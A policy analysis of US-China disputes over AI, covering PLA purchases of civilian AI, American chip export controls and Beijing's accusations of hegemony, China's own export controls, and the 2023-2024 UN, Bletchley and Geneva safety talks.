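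This evidence shows that the PLA buys AI from civilian companies and universities, on a scale that seems to be growing. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. Washington was right about these purchases, though it had less public proof in 2020 than it has now. The contracts offer little support for the stronger claim that any Chinese company will hand its technology to the military on demand. The PLA would hardly need to advertise its requirements and pay suppliers if it could take what it wanted, though it could also be making secret demands. The notices record who sold to the PLA but generally not where the components came from, so they cannot confirm the theft and diversion of foreign technology at the centre of the 2020 proclamation.

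The accusation is hard to turn into a precise policy because most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the study face no American sanctions, and new companies can appear faster than officials can investigate them. CSET's *China is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the study, as saying, "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy." Washington had taken that approach some years before. If officials cannot tell which Chinese companies serve the PLA, they can keep a technology from nearly all of them, and in October 2022 they tried to do this with advanced AI chips.

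## 2022 to 2023: chip export controls and Beijing's accusation of hegemony

Until October 2022, the Commerce Department had mostly restricted exports to named Chinese organisations, such as the companies it had listed over Xinjiang. On October 7, it began restricting the chips themselves, requiring American suppliers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in China, civilian or military. Commerce expected to refuse most applications.

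### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together, and slow links leave chips idle.

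BIS also tried to stop China from making such chips itself. Suppliers needed a licence to equip any Chinese factory that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (an industry label for how advanced a production process is), or comparably advanced memory chips. According to BIS's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for multinationals' factories in China. American engineers also needed a licence to help such factories. If a factory abroad, for example in Taiwan, used American tools or software to make an advanced chip for a Chinese customer, American law treated the chip much as if it came from the United States.

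BIS justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track and repress its citizens. It applied the controls to the whole country because military-civil fusion made it hard to tell which purchases would reach the armed forces.

The published evidence for these grounds was uneven. BIS quoted an American intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, but the quoted passage was about warheads and missiles, not AI chips. The limits are hardest to justify on the ground of repression. The Xinjiang police platform that Human Rights Watch examined ran largely on simple if-then rules, and face recognition can run on chips far weaker than those covered by the export rule. Withholding the best chips might hold back future surveillance systems, but it would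 have done little to hinder that platform.

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, soon got round the rule legally by selling Chinese customers the A800, which computes as fast as its A100 but has slower links. BIS concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well, and on October 17, 2023 it dropped link speed as a criterion and added a measure called performance density, which divides a chip's performance score by its area in square millimetres.

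CSET explained at the time that officials wanted to restrict weaker data-centre chips too, because a Chinese company could make up the difference by buying more of them. Lowering the performance limit alone would also have restricted obsolete chips and ordinary gaming hardware, so officials added a density test to separate newer chips, which pack more computing into the same area, from old ones. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. A band of data-centre chips below those thresholds and the strongest gaming chips needed only advance notice to BIS.

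Nvidia's published specifications show how the company's products compared with the limits.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800, an A100 altered for China | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20, designed for China after the 2023 rule | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |
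| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence |

The H20 scored just under 2,400, the lowest score that required advance notice for chips of its density. It was much slower than the A800 at raw computing, but its large, fast memory suited it to running trained models.

The 2023 rule also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS would normally approve sales to countries not under an American arms embargo, unless the buyer was headquartered in China or another embargoed country. CSET noted that BIS had not previously used the location of a company's headquarters to stop buyers from evading its controls.

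### A large lead and a small yard

Three weeks before the first rules came out, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind them. The United States had long followed a "sliding scale", staying a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies. He said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that this was no longer enough for advanced chips, where the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He described the policy more mildly in April 2023 at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), he said the government was protecting its technology with "a small yard and high fence" and that the controls covered "a narrow slice of technology" that could shift the military balance.

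Pursuing the largest possible lead tends to enlarge the yard, although a government could follow both formulas by trying to stay as far ahead as possible in only a few technologies. When Nvidia found a permitted chip that could do the restricted work, BIS had to restrict that chip too, and then exports to countries through which Chinese buyers might get it. Within a year, BIS expected a "bigger yard" and a "higher fence" to work better, as CSET put it.

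The formulas also call for different tests. Officials need to ask whether a given chip would help the PLA if their concern is the military balance. If they want the largest possible lead, that question is unnecessary, because any Chinese progress narrows the lead, including progress in medicine or advertising. The actual limits depended on how powerful a chip was, with little regard to who would use it, so the September 2022 speech is the better guide to them. Sullivan was right to point out at Brookings that trade between the two countries had just set a record, and the controls left most of it alone. But they restricted AI chips, which China needed for nearly everything it hoped to do with AI, so they were narrow only in the number of products they covered.

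### Beijing's argument

Beijing replied within a day. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry, quoted by Tricontinental, a left-wing research institute, said that the United States was abusing export controls to "wantonly block and hobble Chinese enterprises" in order to keep its "sci-tech hegemony". The ministry expanded this into a paper on American power in general, which China Daily carried in February. *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023) argues, roughly, that the United States holds monopolies in technology and keeps them by suppressing competitors, using national security as an excuse and making other countries join in. It says that poorer countries, which have as much right to technology as rich ones, suffer as a result.

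The ministry's best historical example is Japan, an ally that posed no military threat. In the 1980s Washington threatened Japan with tariffs and obtained an agreement on semiconductors. The ministry wrote that Japan's share of the world market then fell from 50 percent to 10 percent. This is real evidence that the United States will use its power to protect an industry, but Japanese chipmakers also lost ground to South Korean competitors and missed much of the growth in processors for personal computers. In the same paper, the ministry complains that Washington lobbied Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. It needed to because Japanese companies are still among the best in the world at making that equipment. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement that the Americans drove Japan's chip companies almost entirely out of global competition.

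Other examples in the paper have less to do with chips. American intelligence did spy on allied leaders, including the German chancellor Angela Merkel, but this does not show why Washington restricted the A100.

#### Overstretching national security

As late as June 2026, China's commerce ministry called security a "pretext" for the chip controls, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel. American law gives this accusation some support. Under the 2018 statute behind the controls, national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited this passage in the 2023 version of *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. Chinese lawyers also quoted it, as proof that Washington wanted economic dominance.

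The two governments agree that the United States is trying to stay ahead, but disagree about whether staying ahead counts as security. The United States argues that it does, because the same chips can train a translation app and a missile guidance system, and an army that falls behind in computing may lose a war. The PLA's contracts with civilian AI suppliers support this argument. However, the argument has no obvious limit, since nearly every advanced technology could help an army.

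Some Americans raised a similar objection. BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule. In one, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad and that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would take the lost sales. BIS answered that it wanted the controls to be as focused as possible. Other commenters wanted more time to adapt before such rules took effect, and BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

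"Pretext" still goes too far, because it implies that officials did not believe in the military danger, and little in the record suggests that. They believed in it and also wanted commercial and technological leadership.

#### Making other countries join in

This part of Beijing's argument is well founded. The rules on foreign-made chips require companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe to follow an American decision about China. BIS itself described the new chip control as "unilateral", while promising to replace it if an international export control body adopted the same limits. Washington had a practical reason not to wait, because the main such body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and Russia, as a member, could block the limits. But the control was still unilateral, and when Sullivan said that allies had "followed suit", he left out the months of American pressure on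 the Netherlands and Japan.

#### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

On December 12, 2022, China took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*, Kanth (2022) quotes Chinese delegates as saying that Washington "bullies other members" into breaking the rules. Beijing argued that the United States was treating China worse than other members and restricting the quantity of exports, both of which trade law generally forbids. In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) reports that Beijing also contrasted the 2,800 items on the American control list with about 1,800 that international agreements cover.

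The treaty's security exception lets a member take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as when there is an emergency in international relations or when trade supplies a military establishment, even indirectly. The United States holds that it alone can judge when the exception applies. TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022) reports that a spokesperson for the US trade representative called the WTO "not the appropriate forum". The trade representative's office took the same position in writing when Taiwan asked to join the consultations. Taiwanese companies earned 26 percent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021.

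WTO judges had rejected that position only days before China filed. Ruling on Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs, they found that they could examine a security defence and that the American one failed because there had been no war or comparable emergency. Washington dismissed the ruling. The chip controls would be easier to defend than tariffs on allies' steel, because chips have plausible military uses. Jaffe weighs precedents going back to Czechoslovakia's 1949 complaint against the United States and calls the legality of the controls "a surprisingly close call".

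The WTO may never rule on China's complaint. Washington has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body for years, so the body has no members and a losing government can stall a case by appealing. More than three years after filing, China had not taken the dispute to a panel of judges, although it added new grievances as late as January 2025. So far, the complaint has been more useful to Beijing as a public accusation than as a lawsuit. Winning might also be inconvenient for China, because a ruling against security-based export controls would apply to its own.

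#### The right to technology

Beijing's broadest claim is that the controls violate developing countries' rights in science and technology, as People's Daily put it in June 2026. *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, an essay translated by Tracking People's Daily, argues at more length that a few countries hold most of the digital world's resources and write most of its rules, leaving the rest little room to develop.

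When Beijing first made this accusation, the facts hardly supported it. The 2022 chip controls covered only China and Macau, and Sullivan could truthfully say that they were not aimed at emerging economies. China calls itself a developing country, but it has the world's second-largest economy. The accusation has become better supported since then. A 2023 rule required licenses for chip sales to dozens of poorer countries, a January 2025 rule would have capped how many chips most of the world could buy, and a November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Brazil and others. BIS usually meant to approve these countries' purchases, so they faced delay and dependence on American goodwill more than denial.

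China probably has no right to buy another country's chips. Human rights treaties refer to sharing in scientific progress, but none obliges a country to sell a particular product. Beijing's point is stronger as an argument about fairness, and many governments that depend on imported chips are inclined to accept it.

### From Huawei's chips to rented ones

The Trump administration alternately tightened and loosened the controls. In May 2025, on the day it rescinded the cap, BIS announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world broke American export controls. It reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology and without a licence, and American law forbids people to deal in goods they know were produced through a violation. BIS soon softened the text to a warning that using the chips risked breaking the controls. Beijing threatened legal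 action against anyone who helped to enforce the guidance. This episode supports Beijing's complaint of "long-arm jurisdiction" more than any other, because the guidance, taken literally, meant that a Chinese company could break American law by running a Chinese chip in China.

By then the H20 was Nvidia's main AI product for China. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for it, citing the risk that buyers would use it in a supercomputer, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments. The administration reversed its decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the chip in China.

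These decisions helped Beijing's case more than its own paper had. A payment to the Treasury did not reduce any danger the H20 posed to American security, and if the chip posed none, the ban in April was hard to justify. Lutnick's remark also comes close to what Beijing means by hegemony. It has a security rationale, since a rival who depends on American chips has less reason to perfect its own, but that rationale contradicts the one behind the ban.

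Beijing then turned against the chip it had wanted Washington to sell, which surprised many observers. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors", hidden features that would let someone remotely track or disable a chip. It cited American lawmakers who wanted chips to report their location. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. The regulator offered no technical evidence of a backdoor, and a bill in Congress about future chips is not evidence that chips already on sale contain one. Officials later discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

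Beijing reasoned that a foreign supplier could do harm and its government might want it to, so the product was a threat. Beijing calls much the same reasoning overstretching when Washington applies it to Huawei. Still, Beijing had reason to worry, since Washington had just shown that it could stop sales overnight. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, saying that each country wants to ensure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint" over it. That would explain why Beijing objected to the ban and then to the chip.

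In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200's performance score is more than three times the limit BIS set in 2022. BIS changed its rules in January 2026 so that it would review applications case by case instead of probably refusing them. Chinese officials were slow to let the chips in.

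Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, a gap CSET identified in 2023. BIS moved to close it only on November 16, 2026, with the rule that Beijing called economic coercion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. The rule took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), although Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) had reported a 90-day delay.

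By then the policy was hard to describe as a single strategy. Within a year Washington had agreed to sell China the H200 and forbidden data centres abroad to rent out comparable chips to Chinese companies without a licence. The administration was divided over how to regulate the chips, and it issued the new rule in the week of Trump's visit to China, as Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) notes. House Democrats were asking whether officials had mishandled an investigation into chips that may have reached China through Singapore.

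### Beijing's own export controls

China has also made increasing use of its own export controls. In July 2023 it announced that from August exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need and that China produces more of than any other country. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, but it suspended the ban a year later. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it required export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons.

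The commerce ministry went much further on October 9, 2025, citing national security. Companies outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The ministry would decide case by case whether to license materials for making advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. After he met Xi in South Korea at the end of the month, Beijing suspended the October measures for a year but kept the April controls.

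China had already restricted exports of some AI technologies in August 2020, including speech recognition and personalised recommendation algorithms, which complicated the sale of TikTok that Trump was demanding. On October 16, 2026 the commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need an export licence, including some for models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and large clusters of computers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that a company would need permission to install a listed model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. The ministry exempted technology already published in papers or open-source releases, and promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. It said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that its aims included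 preventing misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These controls weaken some parts of Beijing's accusation but not others. Beijing can hardly maintain that regulating trade between other countries is wrong in itself, since its own 0.1 percent rule did that in October 2025. Nor can it easily dismiss Washington's security justification as a pretext while using the same justification itself. The ministry's assurance that the draft affects only a small part of AI closely resembles Sullivan's "small yard" argument. Chinese officials respond that their controls follow international practice and target no particular country, but the 2024 metals ban named the United States.

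Beijing can still say that Washington acted first and on a larger scale, since the United States restricted AI chip exports to all of China nine months before China announced its controls on gallium. This defence is incomplete because China had restricted exports of some AI technologies in 2020 and of rare earths long before that, and had lost a WTO case over the rare earths in 2014. The exemption for open-source technology helps Beijing more. As long as Chinese companies can keep releasing open-weight models, Beijing can tell poorer countries that it shares its AI, and a licence requirement for installing closed models abroad will not bother most of them. But the draft gives officials a legal way to restrict future models before anyone publishes them.

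### Would an American lead make AI safer?

Supporters of the controls also defend them as a way to reduce the risks of AI, including the risk that people lose control of it. Amodei did so in a September 2026 essay that called for a global slowdown in AI development. According to ABC News, he also wanted the restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment to continue because he thought a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world.

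According to this argument, a larger lead gives American laboratories more time to make their models safe. If the leading American laboratory is a year ahead of its closest Chinese competitor, it can spend six months testing and correcting a dangerous model and still be first. If it is only a month ahead, the same delay would let a competitor pass it, perhaps one that tests less. Chips are a convenient target for controls because few companies can make them, whereas ideas spread quickly. A government that controls the supply could also offer chips in return for commitments on safety.

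The argument works only if the controls produce a lead and Americans use it to be more cautious. CSET wrote in 2023 that it was an open question how far the controls would slow China's military use of large models. Chinese models are now often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, as capable. This suggests that any American lead is small, but it does not prove that the controls failed, since Chinese companies might have done better still with unlimited chips. Beijing already wanted its own chips before the controls made the need more urgent. China adopted a national policy for the industry in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

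There is less reason to be confident that the controls will lead to caution. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A president who thinks this way has no reason to give up part of a lead for testing. The controls might give more time to a later government, or to a company that chose to be careful, but they do not make anyone use it.

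Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. Lee asked, from Beijing's point of view, "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if Washington wants help with the safety of frontier models while restricting the computing power needed to build them.

The two governments could cooperate in some ways that require no chips, such as warning each other of accidents, comparing ways of testing models or agreeing to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union for decades, yet Washington still negotiated a hotline and limits on nuclear weapons with Moscow. Sullivan similarly argued on The Cognitive Revolution, an American podcast, that the United States and China can compete hard and still manage the competition through intensive diplomacy, even with very powerful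 AI.

A joint AI slowdown would differ from the nuclear treaties of the 1970s. Those treaties came after the Soviet Union had built an arsenal that roughly matched the American one, so neither side had to accept permanent inferiority. If China agreed to slow down now, with the chip export controls in place, it would be promising to stay behind. Beijing would probably want relief from the controls in exchange, and Washington would have to give up what its officials regard as the source of its lead.

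Checking such an agreement would also be difficult. Researchers have proposed chips that report their location, so that each government could see whether the other was secretly training a larger model. The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its chips had this kind of feature. As long as American officials want location tracking to enforce the export controls, Beijing has good reason to treat it as a weapon, even if it could also be used for safety. The Chinese delegation had already protested against the chip restrictions in May 2024, when diplomats from the two countries met in Geneva for their first official talks on the risks of AI.

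## 2023 to 2024: accusations inside the first safety talks

The protest in Geneva repeated an old complaint. Both governments had already made their accusations at the United Nations Security Council's first debate on the dangers of AI, on July 18, 2023. Over the next sixteen months, American and Chinese officials discussed AI safety in New York, at an English country house, in a Swiss hotel and at a summit in Peru. They usually repeated their accusations, but they still agreed on a few things.

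### The Security Council debate

Britain chaired the UN Security Council debate and invited two outside speakers, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, complained that some developed countries were seeking "technological hegemony", building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing other countries' technology. Jeffrey DeLaurentis, the American representative, said that no member state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". Each man was repeating his government's usual accusation against the other's country, though neither named it.

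The accusations took up only a few sentences. On several other subjects the two speeches were fairly close.

| Subject | Zhang Jun, for China | Jeffrey DeLaurentis, for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Research, health care and a smaller gap between rich and poor countries | Food, education, medicine and the UN's development goals |
| Dangers | Lost privacy, false information, inequality, lost jobs, terrorist misuse | False information, bias, cyberattacks, human rights abuses |
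| Military AI | Responsible defence policies, no autonomous killing by machines, no pursuit of military hegemony | Compliance with international law, and a human chain of command that answers for the use |
| Companies | Leading companies should make clear who is responsible and avoid risky technologies | Companies have a fundamental responsibility to make their systems safe |
| Who makes the rules | The UN coordinates, and each country regulates according to its "national conditions" | Governments, companies and activists work through many bodies, formal and informal |

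Neither man addressed what the other accused his government of doing. Zhang did not mention states that use AI to watch their own citizens, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had raised "authoritarian surveillance" that morning. DeLaurentis spoke about how AI could help development but did not mention that his government was restricting the chips that run it.

They also disagreed about rule-making, each taking a position that suited their own government. If every country may regulate AI according to its own social conditions, foreigners have little standing to object to how its police use cameras. DeLaurentis invited other countries to endorse a US-drafted declaration on military AI. The United States had more influence over that text than it would have had in a UN negotiation.

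Zhang said more than DeLaurentis about losing control of AI. He warned that it might run away "like a wild horse" and wanted people to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". A UN speech commits a government to little, but this one shows that Beijing was willing to publicly treat runaway AI as a serious danger, ten months before its diplomats reportedly dismissed the subject in Geneva.

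Guterres also asked governments to agree that human control over nuclear weapons was essential and nobody should ever give it up. Zeng, giving his personal view, said much the same. The American and Chinese representatives did not take up the idea.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced China's own proposal for international AI rules on October 18, 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The proposal was probably not a reply to the US Commerce Department's tightening of chip controls the day before, since officials can hardly have drafted such a broad text overnight and the forum had been scheduled for months. A year of earlier chip controls had given Beijing reason enough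 to write it. The forum also gave Xi a friendly audience, since most of his guests came from developing countries. Five days later, China's UN ambassador sent the text to Guterres with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mixes accusations with clauses that few governments would dispute. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to keep other countries from developing AI, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text does not mention the United States, but the description fitted US actions on AI at the time better than those of any other government. A line asking "especially major countries" to be prudent about military AI applies to China too.

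Other clauses helped to protect China from Washington's accusations. Beijing wrote that countries should obey one another's laws when they supply AI products, and should not use AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". A Chinese official could cite either clause against an American chatbot that criticised the Communist Party. Beijing also opposed the "illegal" collection of personal data, wording that leaves each government free to decide what its own police may collect. It called for AI that does not discriminate by ethnicity or belief. That clause is as awkward for Beijing as the supply-chain clause is for Washington, because the Xinjiang police app recorded people's religious status.

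Much of the rest of the text concerns safety. Beijing proposed testing AI systems according to their risk, keeping them under human control and making their behaviour traceable. It also supported discussions at the UN about a new international institution to govern AI. American officials wanted some of the same things, but could not endorse the whole text without condemning their own chip policy.

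### Bletchley Park

Two weeks later, on November 1 and 2, Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The invitation to China caused a row. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that nobody could expect it to honour what the summit agreed. Sunak thought a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers.

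Truss had a point about surveillance, but it was not enough reason to exclude China. The summit was mainly about accidents and misuse involving the most advanced models, and refusing to meet China's government would not have made Chinese models any less dangerous. Her doubt about compliance mattered less than it would have for a treaty, because the summit's declaration imposed no specific obligations.

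China and the United States both signed the declaration, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental. An American official later said that both governments had helped negotiate the outcome, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'*. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who led the Chinese delegation, still insisted in his speech that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI, repeating a line from Xi's initiative.

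On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Britain had in effect invited China to discuss principles but left it out of the practical work. Officials had security reasons for this, since testing a model can reveal its weaknesses. Leaving China out also gave Beijing a fair example of the exclusive groups it complained about.

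### The Geneva talks

On November 15, 2023, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments' experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The two governments took six months to arrange the talks. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi met in Beijing in April 2024 and agreed to hold them, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

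Four days before the talks, American officials told reporters that they did not want a joint statement or joint research, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They also said that "our technology protection policies", the subject of Beijing's accusation, "are not up for negotiation". One of them said that the two countries were competing "to shape the rules of the road". NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the officials also planned to repeat their concerns about how Beijing used AI.

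Roughly nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on May 14, according to The Japan Times (2024). The two sides issued no joint account. The White House published its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry posted its version on a social media account, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it.

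| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Who led | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Who else took part | Officials from the White House, State and Commerce | The ministries of science and of industry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
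| Description of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Main message | AI must be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | The UN should lead in governing AI |
| Accusation | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | A "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" |
| What should come next | Open lines of communication | Carrying out what the presidents had agreed near San Francisco |

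Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) reported before the talks that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, would lead the Chinese delegation jointly with the foreign ministry. The commission attended, but Yang alone chaired for China. Neither account lists anyone from a defence ministry, although both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer.

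PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* notes that the American spokesperson did not explain which misuse she meant. Geopolitechs guessed that she was referring to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and that the remark was partly for American voters. Such a vague accusation was hard to answer, because Beijing would have needed to know whether Washington meant cameras in Xinjiang, fake social media accounts or something else before it could deny or change anything.

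In the two readouts each accusation takes up no more than a sentence, but some participants remember the chip dispute dominating the day. Four of them told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Chinese side had treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). China-US Focus, a Hong Kong policy website, likewise reports that the Chinese delegates tried to get the limits on technology transfer reversed. The four participants also recalled that the Americans had arrived with high hopes. That doesn't fit well with what American officials told reporters the week before, though officials often hope for more than they say publicly.

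The recollections date from two years after the event and mainly describe what disappointed the Americans. But according to three accounts, including China's own, the Chinese delegation did raise the chip restrictions. The Americans had no authority to bargain over chips, and Beijing regards its policing as an internal affair, so neither side's accusation had much chance of changing the other's policy that day.

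### Why there was no second round

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at CSET, said at the time that the real test of the Geneva talks was whether they continued. Geopolitechs thought a second round was likely. An American official also expected the first meeting to shape later ones, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). Instead, the talks entered what Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, calls a "two year freeze" in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The freeze ended only when Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue in May 2026.

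The accusations probably used up time and goodwill, but there is no sign that they made either government walk away. The *Global Times* promoted the view that they did, reporting the day after the talks that American hegemony was undermining cooperation, in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). But both governments had called the talks constructive, and within seven weeks the United States backed a Chinese resolution on AI at the UN, which it would not have done if its officials had left Geneva deeply offended.

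Other observers blame the choice of delegates. China sent officials from its department for North America, although its arms control department handles international negotiations on AI. Geopolitechs inferred that Beijing saw the meeting mostly as a matter of Chinese-American relations, much like talks on climate change, while Washington saw it as an exchange between specialists. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in 2026, describes both delegations as generalists without the technical ability to evaluate frontier models, and argues that this was the main reason the channel did not outlast the Biden administration.

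A delegation with more technical expertise might have found more to discuss. Engineers, for instance, could have compared ways of testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, without discussing chips. Such a delegation might also have based the talks in an agency that stays in place when presidents change. But expertise would not have given either delegation permission to trade chips for safety commitments.

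The American election clearly made a difference. In May 2024 RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, warned that a new Trump administration, among other events, might derail the talks by suspending them. After Trump won in November, Chinese officials had little reason to start a long negotiation with people who would soon leave office. The State Department's technology envoy, whose office had helped to lead the American delegation, did not stay on after the change of government. The election explains why nothing happened in 2025, but it explains less well why nothing happened in the six months between the Geneva talks and the vote.

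In July 2024 China suspended consultations on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. That decision did not formally affect the AI talks, but it shows how readily Beijing would suspend a dialogue on safety to protest something it cared about more.

The main problem was that the two governments wanted different things. Geopolitechs reports that American experts worried that China might not take seriously the use of advanced models to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, while most Chinese experts worried about their country's right to develop AI. Some of the Chinese experts thought China was already ahead in regulation, since its companies had to pass safety evaluations and Congress had passed no comparable law. They doubted that Washington could impose on American companies the limits it recommended to others.

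Sullivan told the *Los Angeles Times* that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap". He was describing their distrust, but a limit on frontier models could also have served his stated aim of keeping as large a lead as possible.

This conflict of interest best explains why the Geneva talks produced so little, and the election best explains why nobody tried again for so long. The accusations mostly reflected the conflict. They may have made it worse by encouraging each delegation to treat the other's concerns as a debating tactic, but Washington would still have withheld the chips Beijing wanted even if neither side had mentioned surveillance or hegemony.

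### Two resolutions at the General Assembly

On March 21, 2024, before the Geneva talks, the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. On July 1, after the talks, it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI abilities. Both passed without a vote, and each government co-sponsored the other's text.

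"The United States negotiated very hard with the PRC" over the wording of the American resolution, an official told reporters, according to Breaking Defense. The American and Chinese texts both contain polite versions of the usual accusations. The American one calls on countries not to use AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. The Chinese one calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which Beijing says the chip controls deny it.

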